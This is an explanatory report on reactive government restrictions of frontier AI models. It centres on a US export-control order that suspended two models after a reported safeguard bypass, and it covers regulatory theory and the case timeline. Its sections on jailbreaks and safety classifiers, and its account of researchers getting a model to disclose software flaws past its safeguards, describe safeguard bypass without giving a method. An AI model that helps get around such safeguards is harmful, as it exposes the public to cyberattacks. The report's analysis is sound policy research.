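# Reactive government restrictions on frontier AI models and their effects on users, competitors and policy

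## How frontier models reach users, and what counts as a reactive restriction

On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic, an American AI developer, to deny all foreign nationals access to its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The company could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it withdrew both models from all customers. Users worldwide regained access to Fable 5 on 1 July, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

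Both were frontier models, meaning they were among the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. A few companies build such models, and most people use them as an online service. An access restriction is a government order or request that limits who may use a model, whether or not it bans the model itself. The restriction is reactive when a release, an incident or a reported flaw prompts it and the government had set no standard or procedure for the case beforehand. How far it reaches depends a good deal on how users get access to the model.

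### From an employee's screen to the model

A model consists of its weights, the billions or trillions of numbers set during training. Anyone who has the weights and enough computing power can run the model. The developer of a closed model such as Fable 5 keeps the weights private and sells access to the running system. Customers' software sends requests through an application programming interface (API) to the model, which runs on someone else's computers.

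A claims handler at an insurance company might paste a long policy document into the firm's internal tool and ask for a summary. The tool puts the text and the name of a model into a request, and attaches a secret key that identifies the firm's account. The request need not include anything about the claims handler. In the sample code that AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, published for Fable 5, a request contains the model's name, a limit on the length of the answer and the prompt, with no field for who is asking.

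Many firms send the request first to a model gateway, a service that lets their software reach many developers' models with one key and one address. Vercel, a web-hosting company, runs one. The gateway picks a provider, logs every attempt, and tries another provider or a substitute model if the first one fails.

The gateway sends the request either to the developer's own API or to a cloud reseller. AWS (2026) offered Fable 5 by two routes. Anthropic operates the first, Claude Platform on AWS, and AWS bills for it. AWS operates the second, Amazon Bedrock, itself. According to AWS's *Data protection*, the developer of a Bedrock model generally delivers it to AWS, which copies the software into accounts run by its own staff. The developer cannot enter those accounts or read customers' prompts there, so a request through Bedrock may never reach the developer's servers. Fable 5 was a partial exception.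 Customers had to opt in to sharing their data with Anthropic, which required prompts and answers to be kept for 30 days, and AWS warned them that the data would leave its security boundary.

### Where a government can cut the chain

Any company along this route can refuse to pass the request on, so a government can restrict access through any of them. It could forbid the insurer to use the model, tell the gateway to drop it, or tell the reseller to stop serving it. An order to the developer reaches furthest, because everyone else depends on the developer's permission. In June the US government addressed its order to Anthropic, which then asked AWS to revoke access "for all users in all regions", as Reuters' *BRIEF-AWS- Anthropic Has Asked Us To Revoke Access To Claude Fable 5* reported the same day. AWS did so and told customers that the export-control directive was the reason and that all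 other models were unaffected, according to the notice reproduced in the outage tracker IsDown's *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026). If Bedrock works as AWS describes it, Anthropic could not have switched off that copy itself.

Customers at the end of the chain may learn little about who decided to restrict a model. LLM Gateway's *Claude Fable 5 Access Suspended* told users that the gateway had cut off the model on both its Anthropic and Bedrock routes, that requests would return an error, and that automatic routing would skip the model. It gave the reason as a "usage-policy matter" with Anthropic and did not mention a government, so users could not tell from the notice whether a government, Anthropic or the gateway had made the decision. The notice is undated and may concern a separate dispute.

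An order can also target only the groups that the companies enforcing it can identify from their records. A gateway's records show which account a key belongs to, and a cloud company's records show who pays and which region a request came from, but one corporate account may serve thousands of people of dozens of nationalities. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the June order also covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including some of the company's own employees, so blocking foreign countries would not have been enough. All users lost access because nobody in the chain could identify the foreign nationals at short notice.

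The blog post *Behind the "Chinese Model Reference Line" Rumor* separates four channels through which AI capability reaches people: chips, rented cloud computing, downloadable weights and hosted APIs. Governments can intervene upstream by controlling chips and rented computing, which affects who can train the next model. These controls have very little effect on a model that people already use. To restrict that model, a government has to control access to the API, or to the weights if it still can.

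### Why nobody can recall published weights

The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights, so others can run the model without the developer's help. According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), a developer that hosts its model can still monitor usage, limit the rate of requests, revoke access, update safeguards, investigate abuse and discontinue the model after release. The developer can do none of these things with a downloaded copy. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) therefore treats open-weight releases as irreversible.

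*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI releases, one hosted and one open-weight. In April 2025, OpenAI updated its hosted model GPT-4o, then restored the previous version after outside testers found that the update flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI could not have withdrawn gpt-oss-120b in the same way, because it is an open-weight model with more than three million downloads a month from a single site. A developer can open a closed model later, but *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) points out that no one can retroactively close an open one.

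A government can still order download sites to remove the files, forbid cloud companies to host the model, or punish its use. Casper and colleagues accept that ending a service can make a model much less accessible, though existing copies go on working and spreading. Tse and colleagues note that running and modifying the largest open models takes substantial computing power and expertise. Kimi K3, which the Chinese developer Moonshot AI announced in July 2026 as an open-weight model, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026). Even at half a byte per parameter, the weights would fill 1.4 terabytes, far more than an office computer's memory can hold. Most ordinary users of a model that big will probably rent it from a host. An order can reach that host, but not a well-equipped organisation that already has the files.

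### Jailbreaks and safety classifiers

A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model to do something its safeguards should block. One safeguard is the safety classifier, a separate and usually smaller AI system that checks requests and answers and blocks the dangerous ones. Classifiers miss some dangerous content and block some that is harmless. Anthropic set Fable 5's classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless, as a margin for error. An older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered the blocked requests instead.

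A narrow jailbreak gets a model to perform one specific task it should have refused, while a universal one works for a wide range of such tasks. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make any model fully resistant to jailbreaks. The company had an obvious interest in saying so, since it had just lost two products because of a reported jailbreak. But if the claim is right, finding a jailbreak cannot by itself justify withdrawing a model, because every model would eventually qualify. A usable rule has to grade jailbreaks by severity, and Anthropic concedes that the industry has no agreed way of doing this and that governments have no agreed standard for when to act.

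Classifiers also give a government options besides allowing or blocking a model, provided that somebody hosts it. Zheng (2026), in *Claude Fable 5 access restored on AI Gateway*, told Vercel's customers that the Fable 5 that returned in July was the same model with updated classifiers. Anyone who runs an open-weight model can leave the classifiers out.

### Three tests for a reactive restriction

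Anticipatory regulation consists of rules, tests or triggers that a government fixes before the event they govern. The OECD uses the word more broadly in its 2024 framework for emerging technologies, which takes in foresight exercises and public engagement. For a restriction on a particular model, a narrower sense is more useful, and three questions settle it:

1. Had the government published the standard that the model failed to meet?
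2. Had it defined the trigger, meaning the finding or event that sets the process going?
3. Had it fixed the remedy, including whom the restriction covers and what ends it?

A restriction is anticipatory if it meets all three tests and reactive if it meets none. Speed is not one of the tests. Suppose that a country's law requires a national laboratory to run every new hosted model ten times against a simulated water company's network. If the model takes control of the pumps in more than three runs, the regulator must restrict it to licensed security firms within four hours, and the restriction lapses when the model passes a retest. The laboratory certifies that a model has succeeded in five of its ten runs. The regulator adds the developer's name to an order its lawyers drafted two years earlier, and ordinary customers lose the model within hours. They may be as surprised as Anthropic's customers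 were in June, but the restriction is anticipatory on all three counts, and the developer could have run the same test before release. If the regulator had instead spent six months considering an anonymous complaint and then devised a penalty to fit it, the restriction would have been reactive, even though it came slowly.

The June order does badly on the first two tests. Woodward and Rogoyski find that the government acted without published criteria, and Anthropic says the letter gave no specific details of the national-security concern. The letter has not been published, so the only source for that second point is Anthropic. The remedy is harder to judge because export licences are an old instrument, but legal commentators cited by Woodward and Rogoyski believe no government had previously enforced export controls against access to a running AI model.

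Existing laws often pass only some of the tests. In *The Law of Stop*, the legal scholar Oren Perez (2026) surveys forty AI-governance instruments, two of which are good examples. In South Korea, the head of any central government agency can require an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies. The law provides a broadly worded trigger and a remedy, but Perez doubts that it would work in a real emergency because no dedicated institution supports it. Vietnam's AI law, in force since March 2026, lets the authorities demand suspension, recall or reassessment after a serious incident. The third test, a complete account of when a halted system may resume, is the hardest to pass, and none of the forty instruments does so.

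A rule can pass all three tests and still be a bad one, because its threshold may be in the wrong place and companies may design around it. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026), a proposal modelled on bank regulation, warns that fixed thresholds encourage strategic behaviour near the threshold and recommends tightening them when capabilities advance quickly. Such a rule still counts as anticipatory if the formula for tightening is public. In *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals*, Carvão, Adler and colleagues (2026) raise the related worry that prescriptive rules for a young technology can lock early assumptions into law.

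### The instruments

A state that wants to restrict a model has at least six instruments, and it can use most of them in either a reactive or an anticipatory way:

- **Statute:** a legislature gives a public body the power to order a restriction; under the EU's AI Act the European Commission can require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model.
- **Licensing:** a developer needs official permission before it releases or operates a model; the US executive order on frontier AI of June 2026 expressly declines to authorise this.
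- **Export control:** a company needs a licence to supply a product to foreign countries or foreign persons, as in the June order.
- **Procurement exclusion:** the government stops buying a model, and may bar its contractors from using it, while other customers keep their access.
- **Data-protection order:** a privacy regulator forbids a company to process residents' personal data, which can force a service to close in that country.
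- **Informal request:** officials ask, and the company decides whether to comply; Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, reports that OpenAI was asked to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners.

Few of these were written for AI models that are already running. Perez finds that only seven of forty instruments contain any binding requirement to stop, and only three of those seven apply to a system in operation. An informal request does worst on the three tests because it may leave no public text to check against them, but a company that expects to need the government's goodwill may find it about as hard to refuse as an order.

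### What kinds of evidence exist

Theories of regulation can explain why governments tend to act late and abruptly, but several of them predict the same behaviour, so a single episode will rarely show which theory is right. The record of the June 2026 suspension is detailed but lopsided, with long statements from the company and no published letter from the government. Legal texts establish what powers officials have, but not whether or how they will use them. Other interventions, including older controls on encryption or satellite navigation, provide more cases for comparison, but they differ in so many respects that it is hard to attribute a difference in outcome to any one factor.

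Evidence on users is also limited. Researchers can treat a sudden loss of access like an experiment by comparing people who lost a model with people who did not. But Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days when it became unavailable, so there is almost no record of normal use to compare against. Gateway traffic shows where requests went afterwards, but not whether the substitute model did the work equally well, and customers who complain in public are unlikely to be typical. No one has yet tested any of the proposals for a better procedure in a real emergency.

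## Theories of why governments act late and abruptly

The US government had published no test for Fable 5 before June 2026, and when it acted, customers lost the model within hours. Theories of regulation tend to explain either the delay or the abruptness, but not both. Some advise governments on when they should wait rather than explaining why they do.

### Early ignorance and late entrenchment

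The best-known account of the delay comes from David Collingridge's *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). A society can avoid a technology's harmful effects only if it knows about them and can still change the technology. Collingridge thought these conditions rarely hold at the same time. While a technology is new, nobody knows enough about the harm to justify controls. By the time the harm is apparent, control "has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, 2018).

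*Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) retells Collingridge's example of the car. In 1908 a government could have altered the design of cars quite easily, but nobody could have foreseen the air pollution or the problems with leaded petrol. Today the effects are obvious, but the car is hard to change because so many other things depend on it, which Collingridge called entrenchment. According to Genus and Stirling, he thought technologies were hardest to correct when they had long lead times, large units, high capital costs and specialised infrastructure, and that competition between firms or states made correction harder still because rivals stopped looking at alternatives.

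Frontier AI as an industry has most of these features, but a single hosted model has hardly any. A customer can often switch models by changing a name in a request, and Fable 5 cannot have been deeply entrenched after three days on sale. The June order therefore came when the model was still easy to control but its effects were poorly understood, a stage at which Collingridge's argument would suggest no action. The argument better explains why no rules were in place when Fable 5 was released than why the order was issued.

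Collingridge advised preferring decisions that are quick and cheap to correct if they turn out to be wrong. Croy objects that this flexibility costs money, and that the advice is useless to a developer who can predict nothing, because they cannot tell how much flexibility to buy. The dilemma is less severe if developers can predict some effects, and Croy thinks they usually can. The electric car of 1990 was also new, for example, but its effects were much easier to forecast than those of the car in 1908. A new frontier model is probably more like the electric car, because it resembles earlier models that developers and outsiders have already tested.

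Past cases also count against the strict form of the dilemma. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, re-examines civil nuclear power, which Collingridge regarded as the clearest case. Nobody could calculate the risk of a reactor accident with much confidence, yet the article judges the safety record a remarkable success. A small number of competent organisations run the plants, engineers can build in several layers of protection, and hardly anyone opposes strict control in principle. In the 1970s, biologists paused experiments with recombinant DNA while experts assessed the danger, then resumed under tighter laboratory rules. They acted early despite knowing very little, which the dilemma suggests nobody can do, though the article concedes that they may have been lucky. Hosted frontier models share the reactors' main advantage, which is that only a few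 organisations run them, but open-weight models lack it.

### Law that falls behind

Marchant (2011) argues in *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and the Law* that governments act late because technologies develop faster and faster while legal institutions, if anything, slow down. Legislatures deadlock, agencies struggle to change their rules, and courts take a long time to decide. This mismatch is known as the pacing problem. Marchant expects it to leave some problems under obsolete rules and others without meaningful oversight. Both descriptions fit June 2026, when officials had no published standard to apply and resorted to export controls.

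A rule can go out of date even when lawmakers had every reason to expect the change. *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight* (Marchant, Allenby and Herkert, 2011) includes an example from American air-pollution law. Congress tied its requirements for cleaning up the air to one ozone standard and made no allowance for a change in that standard, even though the same statute directed the Environmental Protection Agency to update it periodically. Once the agency did so, enforcing the original requirements as written would have been absurd.

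Rules about AI may become outdated much faster. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates that the computing power needed to reach a given level of AI capability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 every year. Suppose a law covers only models trained with more than a fixed amount of computing power. Two years later, a developer could match the weakest model the law was meant to catch with between a ninth and a 3,600th of that amount, and the law would not cover the new model.

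An early rule can also target the wrong thing. *Social Control of Technological Risks* lists AI with nanotechnology and synthetic biology as names that cover many different activities, so controls easily catch too much or too little. Researchers easily evaded clumsy attempts to ban cloning and stem-cell research. One of the few advantages of acting late is having a definite target, as an order against two named models does.

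Some of the legal system's slowness is arguably not a fault. Consultation and judicial review are meant to take time, and contract and tort law apply to new products without amendment. In an introduction to the volume by Marchant and colleagues, Andrew Askland considers whether the law could reasonably ignore a technology until it nears the market. He answers that officials who start learning that late may hold up the launch, and that the technology may have become too connected to other systems to change. Even if he is right, slow law explains only the delay, because a deadlocked legislature does not by itself produce any order, let alone one that takes effect the same day.

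### When waiting is rational

Delay can also be the right decision. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) analyzes the development of wild land when development is irreversible and better information will arrive later. Suppose a planner can dam a valley now or wait a year. Building now brings a net gain of 1 in the first year. After that, the dam will turn out to be worth either 10 more or 10 less than the wild valley, with equal probability, and the planner will learn which at the end of the year.

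The two later outcomes average zero, so a planner who ignores the coming information builds now, for an expected gain of 1. A planner who waits gives up that gain and builds only if the news is good, for an expected gain of 0.5 × 10 = 5. Economists call the extra value of keeping the choice open quasi-option value. It does not depend on a dislike of risk, because the planner here cares only about the average result.

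For AI, the argument can favour either caution or patience, depending on which step is irreversible. Publishing a model's weights is irreversible, so a government has reason to be careful beforehand. Opening a hosted model to customers is mostly reversible, so officials may sensibly wait for evidence unless something irreversible, such as a destructive attack carried out with the model's help, is likely to happen in the meantime. Legislators may also hesitate because a bad statute is hard to repeal.

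Barnett lists fifteen developments that could take away governments' ability to restrain AI. Barnett rates five as almost impossible to reverse, including the release of a catastrophically dangerous model, six as difficult, including society's dependence on AI, and four as reversible, including the influence of AI companies. Because governments may not recognise a point of no return before they pass it, Barnett wants them to act soon, with measures that cost relatively little today. The argument depends on that low cost. Arrow and Fisher's reasoning does not support an early rule that is expensive and hard to undo.

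In *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2023), Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman model a technology that spreads through many sectors while society learns how dangerous it is. A sector that has adopted the technology may be unable to stop using it after a disaster. The best course in the model is to adopt slowly at first and faster as evidence of safety builds up. If the possible damage is proportional to the productivity gains, a faster-growing technology should spread more slowly. Firms adopt too quickly when they bear only part of the damage. A single rule for every sector helps but generally does not solve this problem.

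Fable 5's customers had general access, then none, then general access again, which was nothing like this gradual path. The case for going slowly is weaker if society learns about a technology mainly by using it, because slow adoption then also slows the learning.

### Rules before harm, or liability after it

A government can also leave a risk to the courts and let the victims sue. *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell 1983, published in the *Journal of Legal Studies* in 1984) bases the choice between liability and regulation on four considerations: whether the authority or the company knows more about the risk, whether the company could pay for all the harm it might do, whether anyone would sue, and what each system costs to run.

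The reasoning is easiest to follow in a companion paper, Shavell's *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983). Let x be what a firm spends on care, p(x) the probability of an accident, which falls as x rises, and h the harm if one happens. The best level of care for society minimises x + p(x)h. A firm that faces only lawsuits instead minimises x + p(x) × q × min(h, y), where q is the chance that its victims sue and y is the value of its assets.

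With the illustrative values p(x) = 1/(2 + x) and h = 100, the best amount of care is 8, which leaves a 10% chance of an accident. If the firm has assets of only 50 and victims sue half the time, an accident costs it 25 on average instead of 100. It then spends only 3 on care, and the chance of an accident doubles to 20%.

A regulator can demand more care directly, but it does not know how much harm each firm could do. In Shavell's model, it has to set one standard for all firms, based on the average risk, which is too strict for safer firms and too lax for riskier ones. Either regulation or liability can therefore work better. Using both is often best, with a lower standard than regulation alone would need, because the fear of lawsuits pushes riskier firms above the minimum.

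Liability alone seems poorly suited to frontier models. A serious cyberattack could do more damage than the developer can pay for, and the victims may never find out which model the attacker used. But the developer usually knows its own model better than any agency does, so a strict uniform standard would have drawbacks too. This suggests combining liability with a modest standard that models must meet before release.

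Shavell also suggests that societies broadly choose the system that suits the risk already. Frontier AI is an awkward case for that claim, since the US executive order of June 2026 expressly does not authorise licensing. An emergency order does not really belong to either of Shavell's systems. Like a rule, it can prevent harm, but the developer cannot read it in advance and prepare. It also stops harmless uses, which an award of damages does not.

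### Long quiet and sudden change

Political scientists have paid more attention to the abruptness. Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones, in *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993), describe policy as long periods of stability broken by short bursts of change. During the stable periods, a small group of officials, specialists and companies runs a policy field, and most complaints don't reach anyone outside it. Legislators can attend to only a few subjects at a time. A burst can begin when people start to see an issue differently, or when a new committee, court or agency takes it up. The issue then attracts more and more attention, and policy can change greatly in a short time.

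One of Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones's main cases was American nuclear power, whose public image had been worsening for years before the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. In later work on government budgets, they found many tiny changes, few moderate ones, and more huge ones than a bell curve would produce.

Thomas Birkland's *After Disaster* (1997) examines the events that can set off such a burst, which it calls potential focusing events. They are sudden and fairly rare, and the public and policymakers learn of them at practically the same time. They cause harm, or suggest that worse harm is possible, in a particular place or community. Not all of them change policy, but change is more likely if an organised group has a remedy ready. Congress had argued about liability for oil spills for more than a decade when the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in Alaska in March 1989. Congress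 passed the Oil Pollution Act in August 1990.

Eguiluz, Laukyte and colleagues (2025), in *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights*, cite thalidomide, a drug that caused severe abnormalities in more than 10,000 babies. The scandal led the United States to require rigorous clinical trials under the Kefauver-Harris Amendments. Here too the remedy was partly ready, because Senator Estes Kefauver already had a drug bill before Congress when the news broke.

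Both disasters led to statutes that took months to pass and set standing rules, whereas the June order took hours and concerned two named models. A focusing event might therefore explain the order's timing, but it hardly explains its form. A reported jailbreak is also an unusual focusing event, because it suggests that harm is possible but does none itself, and officials may hear of it well before the public does. Carvão and colleagues draw on the legal scholar Cass Sunstein for another explanation: regulators have biases about risk just as other people do, and political salience can lead them to overreact to some dangers and neglect others.

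### Why officials use the powers they already have

A new statute needs a draft, a majority, usually some compromise with the companies it affects, and then an agency with the staff to apply it, while an existing emergency power needs only a legal opinion and a signature. An earlier legislature has already dealt with the political conflict over granting that power, quite possibly for some other purpose. *Social Control of Technological Risks* finds something similar in environmental policy, where dangers that call for new legal authority or new institutions bring more conflict and delay than those officials can handle by adjusting existing controls.

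Export controls are a blunt remedy because they were designed to regulate what crosses a border and who receives it, not to block requests for help breaking into a network while allowing other programming work. An agency needs tests, thresholds and technical staff to draw that line, and it cannot acquire them on the day someone reports a flaw.

A blunt order can still be reasonable as a stopgap. Suppose a precise restriction would take four weeks to design, and dangerous use of the model does harm D each week. A complete ban would prevent that harm but deprive legitimate users of benefits worth C each week. Banning the model in the meantime is worthwhile if D is greater than C. However, the public will blame the agency for D, while users bear the loss of C. Officials who give C no weight will impose the ban however small D is, and they have little reason to hurry with the replacement.

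Governments could use a narrow power just as quickly if lawyers and engineers had prepared it in advance. Proposals for fixed triggers and standing review bodies are meant to provide such a power.

### An illustrative comparison of costs

Whether acting late is a mistake depends on the numbers. The ones below are illustrative, and nobody has measured them for a real model.

A model brings its users 10 units of benefit a week. It has a 0.1 probability of being dangerous, in which case it does harm H in the week before anybody detects the problem. The government can review the model for two weeks before release or act only after release.

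The review delays two weeks of benefit, a loss of 20. It catches 80% of dangerous models, so the chance that the model is dangerous and gets through is 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02. If the review also prevents all later false alarms, its expected loss is 20 + 0.02H.

Acting only after release leads to an expected loss of 0.1H from harm, plus the loss from false alarms. Suppose the government wrongly suspends 20% of safe models for 2.6 weeks, a little less than the June suspension lasted. The loss is 25 per week instead of 10, because users who have built the model into their work also have to find and test a substitute. False alarms therefore add 0.9 × 0.2 × 2.6 × 25 = 11.7 on average, for a total expected loss of 0.1H + 11.7.

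The two totals are equal when H is about 104, or roughly ten weeks of the model's benefits. Above that figure the review is cheaper. More generally, if the review lasts w weeks and the false-alarm rate is f, the break-even harm is (10w − 58.5f) / 0.08:

| False-alarm rate among safe models | One-week review | Two-week review | Four-week review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 125 | 250 | 500 |
| 10% | 52 | 177 | 427 |
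| 20% | Review always cheaper | 104 | 354 |
| 30% | Review always cheaper | 31 | 281 |

Doubling the review from two weeks to four more than triples the break-even harm at a 20% false-alarm rate. A higher false-alarm rate lowers the break-even harm. Once false alarms affect more than about 34% of safe models, a two-week review is the better option even if dangerous models do no harm.

Some of the assumptions favor the review. If it prevents only half of the false alarms, the break-even harm rises from 104 to 177. If it catches 40% of dangerous models instead of 80%, the break-even harm is about 208. The base rate matters most. If only one model in a hundred is dangerous, the break-even harm for a two-week review is about 890. The table also uses the same detection rate for long and short reviews, which probably understates the value of the four-week review.

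The example also suggests how a government could act late without anyone intending it. Developers complain in advance about a delayed launch, but nobody lobbies against a false alarm that has not happened yet. Officials who count the 20 units for delay but forget the 11.7 for false alarms will put the break-even point at 250. They will therefore wait when H is between 104 and 250, even though a review would have been better for society as a whole. Officials who instead ignore the losses from delay will review everything.

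### Evidence that could tell the theories apart

The June suspension is consistent with several of these explanations, so it cannot show which is right. Governments' behaviour is also the wrong test for theories that are mainly advice, because officials may ignore good advice. Evidence that one of its assumptions is false would undermine such a theory.

| Theory | What would count against it |
|---|---|
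| Collingridge's dilemma | Officials repeatedly forecast the harms of new models correctly, or cheaply change AI systems on which most firms already depend |
| The pacing problem | Countries with fast legislatures and recent AI statutes issue unannounced orders as often as countries with slow ones |
| Option value, as an explanation | Officials take no more care over irreversible open-weight releases than over hosted ones |
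| Option value, as advice | Waiting brings no information that would change the decision |
| Shavell on rules and liability | Developers that expect few lawsuits, or could not pay for the harm, take as much care as those that would pay in full |
| Acemoglu and Lensman on gradual adoption | The danger shows itself only after wide use, so a slow start teaches society very little |
| Long stillness and focusing events | Restrictions arrive in steady, moderate steps, or at times unrelated to incidents and public attention |
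| The low cost of existing powers | Officials who have a narrow power ready for use still choose the blunt one |

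## The June 2026 suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The 12 June order came three days after Anthropic released the two models and about a day after officials heard of a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Most of the record comes from the parties to the dispute. Anthropic published statements on 12 and 30 June. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, gave the administration's side in a post on X, and reporters saw copies of two letters from the Commerce Department.

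Most of the remaining detail comes from unnamed people close to one side or the other who spoke to reporters at Axios (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026), Politico (*Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic*, 2026) and Fortune (Herrera and Nolan, *The week that changed AI*, 2026). A letter that five Democratic senators sent to the administration on 3 August (U.S. Senate, 2026) gives the same main dates but no new evidence about what triggered the suspension.

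| Date and time (Eastern) | Event | Who says so |
|---|---|---|
| Tuesday 9 June | Anthropic releases both models | Anthropic |
| Thursday 11 June | Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, tells White House officials and then Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent about a bypass | Two people familiar with Amazon, to Herrera and Nolan |
| Friday 12 June, morning | Senior officials meet to discuss the model | Officials, to Politico |
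| About noon | Officials ask to speak to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei | A person close to Anthropic, to Politico |
| 1 pm | Officials give Anthropic 90 minutes to take the models down | An Anthropic source, to Axios |
| 5:21 pm | The Commerce Department's letter arrives | Anthropic |
| About 10 pm | Users lose Fable 5 | Axios |
| Friday 26 June | The department allows some US organisations to use Mythos 5 | Anthropic and the U.S. Senate letter |
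| Tuesday 30 June | The department lifts the controls | Anthropic and the U.S. Senate letter |
| Wednesday 1 July | Fable 5 returns worldwide | Anthropic |

### From release to withdrawal

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model. Anthropic put Fable 5 on general sale with strong safeguards. It released Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, only to trusted partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for organisations that defend software against attack. A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company had notified officials of the release several times and that they did not object. *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models*, a Financial Times story carried by The Irish Times, cites people close to the matter as saying that agencies within the Commerce Department had tested Fable 5 and approved it for launch. If they are right, the department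 restricted a model that its own agencies had cleared days earlier.

Amazon's researchers then got Fable 5 to reveal software flaws that its safeguards should have stopped it from disclosing, and Amazon told Anthropic. That Thursday, Jassy mentioned the finding to White House officials during a call about something else. According to Herrera and Nolan, they encouraged him to take it to Bessent. A person familiar with Amazon's discussions suggested to Politico that the company was instead responding to a government request for feedback. In *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down Anthropic's model*, Nolan (2026) could not establish whether Amazon had run the tests at the government's request. Amazon will not discuss the matter.

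Jassy reportedly told Bessent that he was worried about the cyber capabilities of all frontier models, including those of other developers, but the order covered only Anthropic's. At least five other companies also called officials on Thursday evening and Friday morning, according to Axios. FOX Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* goes further, reporting that Amazon and five other companies all found a way to access the full cyber abilities of the more advanced model. Neither outlet names the five. Anthropic, however, understood that the government had received only one potential jailbreak.

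Amodei joined three calls on the Friday with about half a dozen senior officials. Accounts of those calls conflict. A senior White House official told Politico that the administration had begged Anthropic for hours to cooperate, while a person close to the company said that officials had simply declared a 90-minute deadline and given no details of the threat. If the 90 minutes began at 1 pm, they ended at 2:30, almost three hours before the letter arrived.

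It is less clear what the officials had already decided by then. The Anthropic source who spoke to Axios said that Amodei's conversations came after officials had told the company that export rules were coming. If so, he was arguing against a decision they had already made. If the officials are right, he could still have prevented the rules.

President Trump approved the restrictions, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in the Washington Examiner's *Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses* (2026). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter required Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving either model to a foreign national anywhere in the world, and threatened criminal and civil penalties. The letter cited export-control laws, but whether these apply to a running model is contested. Bloomberg saw a copy and found no explanation of why the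 restrictions were necessary, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). This supports Anthropic's complaint that the letter did not specify the danger.

Users lost the models less than five hours after the letter arrived. The case shows that a government can remove a hosted model worldwide in an evening by writing privately to its developer, though one case cannot show how often governments will do this. Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce under secretary responsible for export controls, seemed to regard the power as reusable. He told a House hearing in July that companies now know his bureau has tools to limit a model's distribution if they do not follow the voluntary review process in the June executive order (S&P Global, 2026).

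### Why Americans lost access too

The letter did not forbid Americans to use the models. But under US export rules, sharing controlled technology with a foreigner in the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country, which is known as a deemed export. Blocking connections from abroad would therefore not have been enough for a company that could not check its users' nationality.

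An approximate nationality check would have left Anthropic legally exposed. As an illustration, if it had kept the service running for 50 million users and 99.9% of them were American, the other 50,000 would have been foreign nationals using the model without a licence. Anthropic would have risked penalties for each of them. It puts the model's reach at hundreds of millions of people, so even a very good check would have let many foreign nationals through.

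The legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein points out in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) that controls on the model could also block access for some of Anthropic's own foreign researchers, whom the company needed to fix the problem.

Albergotti (2026), in *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, writes that Anthropic "chose" to remove the models completely. This is true in a narrow sense, because Anthropic could perhaps have kept serving a few customers who already verify their employees' citizenship, such as some government agencies. Partial service would have been much easier if the department's first letter had exempted whole organisations together with their foreign employees, as its second letter did two weeks later, because nobody would have had to check individuals.

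### The case that Anthropic should have acted

Sacks wrote that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had found a way to bypass the guardrails that separate Fable 5 from the unrestricted cyber abilities of Mythos. The administration asked Amodei to fix the bypass or withdraw the model. According to Sacks, Amodei declined, and the administration then reluctantly imposed the controls. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) reproduces the start of the post, where Sacks says he is setting out what he believes after conversations with people inside and outside government, so at least part of his account is second-hand.

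There is still a serious case for the suspension. Anthropic itself says Mythos 5 is better at finding and exploiting software flaws than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. In *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026), the cybersecurity researcher Peter Girnus remarked that a company which describes its product as a munition in every press release will eventually find a government that believes it. Two days later, Kahn noted that Mythos was the first model to complete both simulated environments that the UK's AI Security Institute uses to test hacking ability.

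Only the safeguards kept those abilities from the general public. The warning about the safeguards came from Amazon, which had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and had little to gain from a false alarm. A White House official told Politico that the administration had consulted the National Security Agency (NSA) about Amazon's findings and felt that it had "proof". Officials could not be sure that Friday what else an attacker might do with the method, and although they could restore a hosted model later, they could not undo a successful attack on a bank or a power grid.

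The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz accepts part of this argument in *The Once And Future Fable #3* but denies that there was any jailbreak. He thinks Anthropic should have taken Fable 5 down when officials asked, because a government that asserts an emergency deserves some deference before anyone has examined its reasons.

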